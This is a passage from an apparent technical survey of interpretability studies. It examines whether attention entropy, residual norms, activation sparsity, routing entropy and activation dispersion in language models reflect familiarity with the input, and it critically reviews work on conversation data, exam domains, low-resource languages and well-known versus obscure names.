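For the first head, the terms that depend only on s add up to 0.227 nats and the last term is 0.138, for a total of 0.365. Reporting s and H_rest separately would show whether a domain changes the size of the sink or how a head distributes attention over the text. H_rest alone would also be misleading, because in this head it describes only 6 percent of the attention weight.

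Leaving out the first token also misses sinks at other positions. Guo and colleagues note that a punctuation mark can be a sink in Llama 2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore add up the attention each token receives from all later positions, which reveals a sink at any position. This method identified a head in Pythia 410M whose sink was not the first token.

In part of their analysis, Chen and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. The product is small for an attention sink on the first token because that token's value vector is very short.

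## Human conversation compared with web text, code and mathematics

If low attention entropy marks a familiar domain, a domain that is rare in the training data should have higher entropy than a common one. In *Are Human Conversations Special?*, Jawale, Animesh and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 40 layers of 40 attention heads. They concluded that the model is less familiar with real conversations than with web text, code or mathematics, and that developers should train models on more real conversations. Four of the five authors worked at Symbl.ai, whose platform processed the conversations they used.

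### How rare conversation is in training data

Jawale and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to separate conversations from other documents, using about 194,000 examples, half of them conversations. They ran this classifier on a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It labelled 0.0085 percent of the sample as human conversation, or about 85 pages in a million. Adding the classifier's stated error rate of 0.0043 percent gives their upper limit of 0.0128 percent.

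Such a low share is hard to measure. If the classifier wrongly accepts 43 of every million ordinary pages, about half of the 85 per million it labels as conversation are mistakes. That error rate, 0.0043 percent, amounts to about 8 errors in all 194,000 examples, and the paper does not explain how such a small rate was measured. The classifier may also miss conversations that look unlike its training examples, which would make the true share higher. Transcripts of real conversation are clearly rare on the web, but the estimated share could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

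Meta did not publish the composition of Llama 2's training data. Jawale and colleagues assumed that it resembled that of the first Llama, with about 82 percent web text, 4.5 percent code and 2.5 percent scientific papers, which partly overlap with mathematics. On this assumption, natural conversation made up 0.007 to 0.0105 percent of the training data. The estimate leaves out text that only resembles natural conversation, such as film scripts and forum threads, but a model can also learn from such text how people take turns.

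### Distance, dispersion and interdependency

The comparison used 1,000 samples from each domain. The conversations were unscripted and came from business and private settings, and personal details in them were replaced with synthetic ones. The web pages came from Common Crawl, the code from GitHub and the mathematics from Proof Pile 2, a collection of mathematical texts.

*Attention distance* is the average number of positions between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

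D = Σ aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ aᵢⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of tokens in all texts of a domain. A token that gives half its attention weight to itself and half to the token ten positions back has a distance of 5. The authors call attention entropy *Dispersion*. Their third measure, the *Interdependency Factor*, is the mean attention weight between two different tokens. They calculated it for the middle layer, after averaging over heads and texts, with 512 tokens in each text.

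| Domain | Assumed share of training data | Attention distance, compared with web text | Attention entropy | Interdependency Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 82% | 0 | 0.0083 | 100.2 |
| Code | 4.5% | +4.60 | 0.0083 | 106.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | +4.78 | 0.0085 | 110.8 |
| Conversation | 0.007–0.0105% | +10.39 | 0.0098 | 141.9 |

Conversation has the highest value on all three measures, and its entropy is 18 percent higher than that of web text. The difference in entropy is most visible between layers 22 and 36. Code has longer attention distances than web text in the first half of the network and shorter ones in the deeper layers, which Jawale and colleagues attribute to the local structure of programs.

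The absolute values are hard to interpret. An entropy of 0.0083 nats would mean that a typical head puts about 99.9 percent of its weight on a single token. This does not fit the high entropy that the authors found in the early layers, so they probably rescaled the values without describing how. The Interdependency Factor has a similar problem, because attention weights never exceed 1 and so cannot average 100. The published values would make sense as sums, in which case tokens gave about 20 percent of their weight to other tokens in web text and 28 percent in conversation.

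Those percentages are low for a model in which most heads have a sink on the first token, so the sums may leave that token out. If so, the factor would rise whenever the sinks weaken. Weaker sinks could also raise the entropy curves that Jawale and colleagues plotted after removing the first token, in which layers 27 and 29 stand out for conversation. They do not mention rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, a head that divides its remaining attention evenly among ten words has an entropy of 0.31 nats if the sink takes 94 percent of the weight, and 0.78 nats if it takes 80 percent. Weaker sinks could explain two of the three results, but they would normally shorten the attention distance, since the first token is the most distant one.

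The paper also plots the hidden states, which are the residual-stream vectors, with t-SNE. This method draws high-dimensional vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. In the first layer, the four domains formed separate clusters fairly close to one another. In the middle layer, web text and code overlapped, while conversation and mathematics lay far from both. The last layer looked similar, but web text and code were slightly better separated.

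Differences in vocabulary alone could produce such clusters. Mathematics is as isolated as conversation in the plots, although its entropy is close to that of web text, so the plots don't support the idea that scarcity sets conversation apart. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, since t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

### Scarcity or structure

The best evidence for the authors' inference is that, across the domains in the table, each measure rises or stays level as the assumed share of the training data falls. The sizes of the differences fit the inference less well. Llama 2 was trained on about 18 times as much web text as code, yet the two have the same entropy, and nearly all of the variation is between conversation and the other three domains. Entropy may rise only when a domain's share of the training data is extremely low, or conversation may differ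 for some other reason.

Jawale and colleagues write that high entropy suggests a domain is "more complex or less familiar to the model", but their data don't separate these two explanations. They also suggest that very low entropy might be a sign of overfitting, so few results would count against their interpretation. They report no task scores on conversations and no perplexity, so their conclusion that the model processes conversation poorly is based on attention alone.

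Differences in text length could produce part of the pattern. The authors do not describe matching the texts for length when they calculated distance and entropy. In a head that attends evenly to everything, the average distance in a text of n tokens is (n − 1)/4, so about 42 extra tokens would add the 10.39 positions found for conversation. Raising that head's entropy by 18 percent would take a larger difference, for example from 200 tokens to about 520. Length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because conversation also had the highest Interdependency Factor, which was measured on texts that all had 512 tokens.

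Turn-taking and long-range reference are harder to rule out. In a transcript with three speakers, "I" refers to a different person from one turn to the next, and "that" may refer to a proposal someone made twenty turns earlier. A model that handles this well has to attend to distant tokens and to several possible referents. Speaker labels also recur, and a head that attends to them will divide its weight among many copies. These features would raise both attention distance and entropy even in a model trained only on conversation.

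To test whether unfamiliarity or the structure of conversation causes the high entropy on transcripts, researchers would need to vary a model's exposure to transcripts while keeping the test texts fixed. They could train several copies of a model, with transcripts making up 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the training text. Each copy would need the same total amount of text, because entropy tends to fall as training goes on. Researchers would then measure each copy's entropy on web text and on the same unseen transcripts, cut to equal length. If unfamiliarity is the cause, entropy on the transcripts should fall as their share of the training text rises, while entropy on web text stays about the same. If the structure of conversation is the cause, entropy should hardly differ between copies.

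An easier experiment would use one model and edit the transcripts, for example by removing the speaker labels or replacing each pronoun with the name it stands for. A fall in entropy would suggest that the structure of conversation had raised it. The result would be less conclusive, though, because the edited transcripts would also look more like ordinary web text and so be more familiar to the model.

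### Hidden-state spread on exam questions

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, compared domains by the size of activations instead of by attention. They ran 5,000 questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, through four generative models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. At each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the coordinates of the last token's vector.

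This spread is closely related to the residual norm. For a vector with d coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

‖x‖² = d(σ² + μ²)

If the mean is close to zero, the spread is simply the norm divided by √d.

The spread rose with depth in all four models and all domains. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that deeper layers become more sensitive to the characteristics of each dataset. But norms grow with depth on almost any text, so we can't use the rise alone to distinguish domains. The separation between the domains' curves is more informative. It remained when they added 5,000 questions from other sources, including school mathematics problems and legal cases, so the format of one exam collection is unlikely to have caused it. DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, showed no clear pattern.

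The study did not relate the spread to exposure. Versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on specific tasks kept largely the same separation between domains, which is slight evidence against such a link. If familiarity determined the spread, the extra training might have shifted the curves, although fine-tuning adds little text compared with the original training.

The paper also uses the hidden states to decide which of several models should answer a question, and reports accuracy 12.3 percent higher than with models fine-tuned for the domain. To choose a model this way, the hidden states only need to show what kind of question was received. A biomedical question can produce a recognisable pattern whether or not the model can answer it correctly.

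### Profiles of 24 benchmarks

How a question ends can affect a measurement taken at its last token more than the question's domain does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the questions of 24 benchmarks through the model without asking for an answer and recorded attention entropy and *activation sparsity* at the last token of each question. They calculated attention entropy after averaging the weights of all heads in a layer. Activation sparsity is the share of a vector's coordinates that lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

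Sparsity also depends on the norm. If the coordinates are normally distributed around zero, about 8 percent fall within 0.01 of zero when their standard deviation is 0.1, but only 4 percent do when it is 0.2. Doubling a vector's norm without changing its direction therefore roughly halves its sparsity.

The benchmarks differed most clearly in the sparsity of the lower layers. Attention entropy, which has a similar depth profile on most text, showed a weaker pattern there. Sparsity was highest on one test each of logic, common misconceptions and everyday physical knowledge. It was intermediate on five mathematics benchmarks and lowest on science questions, medical questions, and tests of social and general common sense.

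Wang and colleagues then checked what these differences depended on. Sparsity had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with a benchmark's average question length, but adjusting for length barely changed the order of the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Adding a line with the word "Answer:" to the end of every question brought the benchmarks closer together and lowered the rank correlation with the original order to 0.37, so much of the apparent difference between domains had come from the last token.

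They found no significant difference in lower-layer sparsity between benchmarks that mainly test knowledge and those that mainly test reasoning, with or without the added line, so they drew no conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from this measure alone. These checks covered only sparsity, so the entropy profiles could still reflect the length or ending of the questions. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also measured the last token, so some of the separation between their domains may come from how texts in each domain typically end.

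A profile of the question alone also cannot determine how well the model will do. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the same Qwen model scored 38.6 percent with a standard prompt and 83.3 percent with a prompt to reason step by step. The profile is identical in both cases because it does not include the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers within a benchmark, which removes the general difference between domains. They had the model answer SciQ, a set of school science questions, and recorded attention entropy at 101 evenly spaced points in each answer. Average entropy hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, but variation in entropy within an answer separated them somewhat better. A randomly chosen wrong answer had more variable entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 71 percent of the time in layer 3, 57 percent in layer 14 and 73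 percent in layer 22. The difference also appeared on MathQA and on LogiQA, the logic test.

This result could still depend on length, because the maximum entropy rises as the answer grows. After a 150-token prompt, the maximum rises from 5.01 to 5.52 nats over a 100-token answer, and to 6.31 nats over a 400-token answer. Taking 101 points from each answer equalizes the number of measurements but does not remove this trend. If wrong answers tend to be longer, their entropy will vary more for that reason alone.

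The same researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the correct option from the last token's vector before the model answered. The probe did much better on SciQ than on LogiQA or MathQA. Different instructions changed how much attention the last token gave to the instructions, but the gap in probe accuracy between the datasets remained. The last token's attention can therefore change considerably without much effect on whether its vector contains the answer.

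### The same puzzles after different training

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* comes closer to the missing comparison because it applies the same measurement to the same puzzles after different training. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The researchers trained three small models on either small or large grids. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, solved 24.3 percent of large-grid puzzles after training on small grids and 65 percent after training on large ones.

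The entropy profiles come from one small-grid and one large-grid puzzle that all three models solved after large-grid training and failed after small-grid training. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two kinds of training produced almost indistinguishable profiles, even though only large-grid training led it to solve the puzzles. In T5Gemma, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, entropy stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the network after small-grid training. After large-grid training, it dropped from the middle layers onwards and reached about 1 nat. The third model, a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen, showed only modest differences between the two kinds of training.

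Taken alone, T5Gemma's profile would support the idea that competence brings focused attention, and Qwen3-1.7B's would contradict it. The researchers treat the profiles as exploratory rather than primary evidence. They had only two puzzles, chosen for their outcomes, and one model of each type. The entropies also have different maximums, because T5Gemma's figures describe the decoder's attention to the encoder's output, whereas those for the other two models describe attention within a single sequence.

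The researchers blocked attention to one part of the prompt at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer to find out which parts the models depended on. T5Gemma's decoder clearly depended on the worked examples over many layers where its attention was widely spread, so broad attention did not prevent it from using the relevant part of the prompt.

### Routing entropy in low-resource languages

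Another kind of entropy, *routing entropy*, can be lower for unfamiliar text. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Routing entropy measures how evenly the router spreads the tokens of a text collection over the experts. It uses the formula for attention entropy, applied to each expert's share of the assignments, with base-2 logarithms. With 128 experts, the maximum is 7 bits. If the router uses only 16 of them, all equally often, the entropy is 4 bits.

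Routing entropy describes how a whole collection of tokens is distributed across feed-forward blocks, while attention entropy describes how a single token's attention is distributed over the context, and either can change without the other.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English in two models with about 30 billion parameters, both trained on far less Hebrew than English. The texts were 1,300 passages, mainly from TED talks, with the same content in both languages. In the last layers, routing entropy dropped sharply for Hebrew but hardly at all for English. The researchers found a similar drop for Japanese. Here, more concentrated routing goes with less training data, so low entropy does not always mean that the input is familiar.

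Their study also varied the models' exposure to Hebrew while keeping the test passages fixed, which the comparison of conversation with web text did not do. They trained both models further on a mixture of about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. Routing entropy for Hebrew rose, and the drop in the last layers largely disappeared in one model and became small in the other. Scores on Hebrew benchmarks also improved. Tokenizers divide Hebrew and English differently, which might affect routing, but that would not explain why routing changed for the same Hebrew passages.

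However, Bar Joseph and colleagues also used a small penalty for uneven use of the experts during the additional training, which directly encourages higher routing entropy. In a trial run without this penalty, routing changed much less. The rise in entropy therefore reflects some combination of more Hebrew text and the penalty, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

Specialised routing may not consistently increase or decrease with exposure. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined ten languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose base version is one of the two models in the Hebrew study, and counted the experts that served mostly a single language. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. Swahili and Bengali, which are rare in it, relied on such experts more than German, French or Japanese did. Chen,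 Cai and colleagues count Japanese among the well-supplied languages, while Bar Joseph and colleagues, in the Hebrew study, treat it as a language with little training data.

Specialised routing can also help a model in a language it handles poorly. The model solved 54.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems in Swahili, compared with 92.8 percent in English. When the researchers blocked the early-layer experts that served mostly Swahili, its accuracy in Swahili fell to 6.8 percent. Blocking the corresponding experts for German lowered accuracy in German only from 88.8 to 85.6 percent.

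## Well-known and obscure names

Names allow a cleaner comparison than whole domains, because researchers can change only the person a sentence mentions. The most direct evidence that residual norms follow familiarity comes from sentences of this kind in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors for a person's name were up to about 5 percent shorter when the model gave a wrong answer that depended little on the name than when it answered correctly. When the wrong answer came from a strong association with the name, the vectors were about as long as for correct answers.

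### Sorting answers by their dependence on the name

Cheang and colleagues took the names of people's fathers, mothers and spouses, and people's dates of birth, from Wikidata, a public database, and turned these facts into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each fact has a single answer that is easy to check and harder to guess than citizenship, which a person's name often suggests. The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete the sentences and compared the answers with the database.

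They then tested how much each wrong answer depended on the name. When a model recalls a fact about a person, early layers add stored information to the name's vectors, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and late layers turn it into an answer. The researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They called a wrong answer an *association-driven error* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an *unassociated error* otherwise.

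For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often occur together in its training data. For a name that rarely appears in that data, the model may choose "Portland" simply because it is a plausible city.

| Answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
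| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The threshold is an average over the correct answers, so many of them must also fall below it. Some unassociated errors may therefore have depended on the name as much as many correct answers did.

### Shorter vectors for unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues compared the average norm of the names in each group of errors with the average for correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, the ratio for association-driven errors stayed close to 1 at every layer. For unassociated errors, it was below 1 in nearly all layers and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with the clearest gap in the earlier layers.

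A 5 percent difference may be large if norms within a layer vary as little as Guda's measurements suggest. But a ratio of averages does not show how much the norms of well-known and obscure names overlap, so we cannot infer from it how reliably a single name's norm indicates familiarity.

Two possible artefacts are unlikely to explain the result. Every sentence begins with words other than the name, so the massive activation at the first token is not included in the averages. The sorting test also does not produce the difference automatically, because normalisation prevents a vector from passing more information to the last token just by being longer.

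Differences in token count or question type between the groups could still affect the results. Tokenizers often cut rare names into more pieces, and the researchers do not describe matching the names by token count. The words before a name could also affect its vectors, because the name's tokens can attend to "father" or "spouse". If one group contained more questions about fathers, its norms might differ for that reason. Comparing names with the same number of tokens within one type of question would address both problems.

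### A sign of recall rather than truth

The last token's attention shows the same division. Cheang and colleagues measured the length of the vector that attention carries from the name to the last token, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In the middle layers, it was large for correct answers and association-driven errors, and smaller for unassociated errors. Yüksekgönül and colleagues had argued that strong attention to the subject of a question signals a factual answer. The new results suggest that it signals recall, whether or not the recalled information is true.

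The researchers also trained probes to separate correct answers from errors. They used 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the probes' AUROCs on Llama 3 8B, along with those of two simpler signals.

| Signal | Correct answers and unassociated errors | Correct answers and association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
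| Probe on the name's vectors | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views help explain the pattern. They separate correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, even though they contain no information about whether a particular answer is right. The model has many associations for a well-known person and few for an obscure one, and a detector can use that difference without measuring truth. When correct answers and errors both come from strong associations, the difference disappears and page views do no better than chance.

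Some of the AUROCs are high because of how the researchers sorted the answers. They defined unassociated errors as those where blocking attention to the name had little effect, so these errors should be fairly easy to detect with a probe on that attention. The probes use whole vectors or sets of attention weights, never the norm alone, and the 5 percent difference in norm could be a much weaker signal.

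In a further experiment, the researchers used examples of unassociated errors to train Llama 3 8B to decline to answer. It then declined in 82 percent of new cases of that kind, but in only 28 percent of association-driven errors, close to the 29.5 percent rate for cases it had previously answered correctly. The model had learned to decline when names were unfamiliar, but it treated false associations much like true ones.

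### Page views as a proxy for exposure

The developers of Llama 3 and Mistral have not published the models' training data, so Cheang and colleagues could not count names in it. They used average monthly Wikipedia page views instead and divided the people into three levels of popularity. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B at the highest and lowest levels.

| Popularity | Correct | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
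|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model makes fewer errors about popular people, but those errors are harder to detect. Association-driven errors account for about 1 percent of wrong answers in the least popular group and 29 percent in the most popular.

Page views are a reasonable proxy for exposure. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the popularity of 525 concepts with how often they occur in the Pile and found a rank correlation of 0.814. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between Wikipedia popularity and exposure, which it measured directly in the OLMo model's fully public training data.

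For an individual name, page views can be a very poor proxy for exposure in training. Someone who became famous after a model was trained has many page views but little exposure. An obscure person may share a name with thousands of others, so the name is common in the training data although facts about that person are rare. Counting occurrences can also mislead. The Pile count for "Dark Souls (video game)" was 49, which is surprisingly low for a well-known game and suggests that the search missed mentions without "(video game)".

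### The source of the claim about frequent names

Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated errors occur more often with shorter vectors and with less popular people. They linked the two findings by citing Kang et al. (2024), the conference version of *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), for the claim that entities more frequent in training tend to have larger norms. They did not compare norms with page views directly.

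But Kang and colleagues measured norms in image classifiers, and did not study named entities or count how often anything occurred in training. They compared ordinary test images with altered or unusual ones, including rotated handwritten digits, photographs with added noise, and sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. In later layers, the unusual images produced smaller internal vectors, and the vectors shrank further as the researchers increased the rotation or noise.

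The cited paper's only experiment with text trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify Amazon reviews from one set of users and tested it on reviews from another. The experiment examined the model's predictions, not its norms, and DistilBERT does not generate text. The citation therefore supports a general expectation that unusual inputs may produce smaller vectors, but not the specific claim that frequent names have larger norms in language models.

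Researchers could test that claim with OLMo by counting how often each name appears in the training data, putting names of equal token length into the same sentence, and comparing the counts with the norms. They could also look separately at the unassociated errors about popular people, which make up 34 percent of answers in the highest group. The norm follows popularity if those names have long vectors, and follows successful recall more closely if their vectors are short.

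### How unfamiliar inputs could produce smaller vectors

Kang and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to how training shapes a network's weight matrices. A trained matrix tends to respond strongly to the few directions that training inputs use and weakly to the rest. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. An input of length 1 that points along the strong direction gives an output of length 10, one halfway between the two gives about 7.1, and one along the weak direction gives 1. An unusual input is more likely to point partly in weak directions, so its output tends to be shorter than a familiar input's.

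The loss can accumulate across layers. If an unusual input keeps only 80 percent of its length relative to a familiar one at each layer, about a third of that relative length is left after five layers. The network also adds learned constants that do not depend on the input, and these come to dominate the output. The prediction then moves towards a fixed default, which is often close to the best guess without seeing the input. In a classifier trained on 70 percent cats and 30 percent dogs, that default would be a probability of 0.7 for "cat".

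The measurements in image classifiers fit this account. As the researchers altered the images more, a smaller share of each vector lay in the strong directions of the next weight matrix. They also proved a version of the result for simplified deep networks without residual connections, attention or normalisation. In very deep and wide networks of this type, each weight matrix comes close to responding to only one direction, so an input that misses this direction in any layer produces a small output.

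Unusual inputs do not always have small norms. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits slightly to mislead the classifier, and the altered images produced larger vectors than the originals at every layer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, blurring reduced the norm, but adding speckled noise increased it. The network also estimated higher ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. On this account, the norm depends on how well an input matches patterns the network has learned, and a strange input can match them very well.

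Two features of language models could weaken the effect. The residual stream carries a token's vector forward even when a block adds little, so the vector for an unfamiliar name would grow more slowly instead of shrinking. Normalisation also restores the vector's length before each block processes it, which should prevent some of the loss from accumulating. Kang and colleagues found the same trend in image networks with residual connections and in others with layer normalisation, so neither feature rules out the mechanism.

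The only direct test of the mechanism on names comes from Cheang and colleagues. They examined the input to the last weight matrix of a feed-forward block and calculated what share of it lay in the matrix's strongest directions:

r = ‖projection of x onto the strongest directions‖² / ‖x‖²

This share was lower for unassociated errors than for association-driven errors in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. But the researchers examined the layer where the norms differed most, and they did not change the share to test whether the norm would change too. A low share also explains only why one block's output might be small, not the length of the whole residual vector.

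The last token's vectors provide some indirect support. At layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and 0.2 for the other two groups. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the name is unfamiliar, the vectors seem to depend more on the sentence's wording and less on the person, much as an image classifier gives a default output for unfamiliar images.

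GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks produced unusually long outputs when given random vectors, which is evidence against the shrinkage mechanism, although no actual name would produce such a vector. The mechanism is therefore plausible for names but not established in language models.

### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

Brzezinka studied familiarity using a property of activations that does not depend on their size. Brzezinka asked four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" in Polish. The names were those of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 nonexistent ones. Further sets covered writers, musicians and cities, with a slightly different question for the cities.

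The measurements come from the neurons of a feed-forward block at the last token of the question. *Activation dispersion* describes how widely the activity spreads over these neurons. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Brzezinka summarised the shares in two ways:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

When a few neurons account for most of the activity, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high and the entropy S is low. Four equal activations have an IPR of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.386 nats. Activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have an IPR of 0.583 and an entropy of 0.837 nats. Doubling every activation changes neither number, so a difference in dispersion, though evidence of familiarity, is not evidence about norms.

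The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for each pair of groups, and the AUROCs from counting the tokens in the name.

| Athletes compared | Activation dispersion | Token count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.946–0.984 | 0.612–0.681 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.971–1.000 | 0.518–0.694 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.699–0.824 | 0.515–0.638 |

The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is the most informative because all the names are real. Dispersion separated the two groups almost perfectly, much better than token count did. But token count does not measure how common the pieces of a name are, so spelling could still have some influence.

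If dispersion measured only familiarity, it should not distinguish obscure names from invented ones. It separated them with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, which Brzezinka treats as an upper limit on the influence of spelling and of how plausible the names look. Part of this apparent difference may arise because each AUROC comes from a search for the layer and dispersion measure that separated the groups best. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of famous and invented athletes and repeated the search, 5 percent of the shuffled sets reached about 0.70 to 0.715. The smallest model's AUROC of 0.699 for obscure and invented names is therefore no better than such a search could find by chance.

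A high AUROC also shows only that two groups differ, not which one has the more concentrated activity, because Brzezinka reports the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. Results at individual layers are not very stable either. Brzezinka cut off the highest 1 percent of values to limit the influence of massive activations. When the cutoff was 5 percent in the smallest model, the AUROC of S at the layer that gave the main result fell to 0.509, although the best layer still reached 0.910.

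Attention entropy at the last token also separated famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.839 to 0.991, or 0.874 to 0.925 after normalisation for length. This is better evidence of a link with familiarity than the comparison of conversation with web text, because the same question surrounds every name. The reported values again do not show whether familiar names had the lower entropy. The heads that separated the groups best also varied between sets of names, and in each model only one or two were among the best 20 for all four sets.

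Probes trained on one set of names usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models seem to represent familiarity similarly for different kinds of names. The main exceptions involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, a probe trained on cities reached an AUROC of only 0.637 on athletes. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for cities and writers, probes trained on writers identified familiar cities almost perfectly. A change in the wording of a question can therefore look like a difference between kinds of names.

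Brzezinka chose the famous names by judgement and did not count how often they appear in the training data. A test with Google's Gemma 4 models suggests that the measure depends on what a particular model has learned, not just on how famous a name is. The signal was strong for cities and writers but weaker for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more confined to Poland. Gemma 4 also gave few fully correct answers about the famous athletes.

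### Familiar names and correct answers

Familiarity was easy to detect even in Bielik models that gave few reliably correct answers. Brzezinka had each model answer every question five times and used another language model, Claude, to grade the answers about famous athletes. Under strict grading, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was not correct all five times for any of the 42 athletes. The three larger models were for 2, 10 and 19 athletes, in order of size. Under more lenient grading, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Dispersion separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC above 0.94 in every model, despite these large differences in accuracy.

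Dispersion was also a poor guide to which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In the largest model, under lenient grading, it separated the 33 athletes with consistently correct answers from the other 9 with an AUROC of 0.681. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer did slightly better, at 0.701. A probe reached 0.929, but Brzezinka treats this as suggestive because the smaller group had only nine athletes. Results for the other models were inconsistent.

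Disagreement between the five answers looked more useful for detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones that the models could hardly describe correctly. Some of the error detection may therefore come from recognising unfamiliar names.

The Bielik models rarely acted on the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined to answer twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusing and hedging less likely, but the larger Gemma 4 model, given the same instruction, declined all five times for 28 obscure athletes, 24 invented ones and 7 famous ones. An internal sign of familiarity can thus exist without affecting what a model writes.

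### Weak results for unfamiliar subject matter

Outside names, the evidence for smaller norms is weaker. Korun (2026, *From Prerequisites to Predictions*) tested GPT-2 small on three groups of 15 prompts. The first group, which Korun calls *coverage gaps*, combined technical subjects in ways the model had almost certainly never seen, such as "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups". The second group had vague openings such as "It is", and the third had ambiguous ones such as "She picked up the bat and". The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens.

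In the last layer, the average norm was 237.3 for coverage gaps and 245.8 for vague openings, a difference of 3.5 percent. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random choices during generation. Coverage gaps had the lowest norm in 19 runs, but their difference from vague openings was statistically significant in only 4, and in 2 after correction for multiple comparisons. Since all the runs used the same 45 prompts, their agreement shows only that the result is stable for these prompts.

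The static embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) showed the opposite pattern. Their average norm was 3.223 for text generated after coverage gaps and 3.112 for text generated after vague openings. Korun attributes the higher norm to rarer words, which tend to have longer static vectors. Unfamiliar subject matter can therefore go with longer vectors at the start of a network and shorter ones at the end.

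Researchers can easily overstate such differences because tokens in one continuation depend on one another, so 15 prompts with 60 tokens each do not amount to 900 independent observations. In the study, treating the tokens as independent made the results look significant 4 to 16 times as often.

### Norms when memory and context disagree

If a larger norm were a general sign of recall, it might show whether a model's answer came from memory or from the text it was given. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) compared these cases in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They gave the models questions with passages that contradicted the models' earlier answers from memory. The models sometimes followed the passage and sometimes repeated their earlier answer.

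Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in residual norm between the two cases. But in layers 20 to 30 of Llama 3 8B, a few coordinates accounted for more of the vector's length when the model followed the passage. Two vectors can differ in this way and still have the same norm, as (5, 0) and (3, 4) do.

This null result does not contradict the finding about names. Both groups contained questions for which the model had an answer in memory, so the subjects may have been equally familiar. Zhao and colleagues also measured the final token, whereas the 5 percent difference appeared at the name's tokens. The result is evidence against using the final token's norm to tell whether a model is relying on memory.

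## Telling training texts from unseen texts by attention

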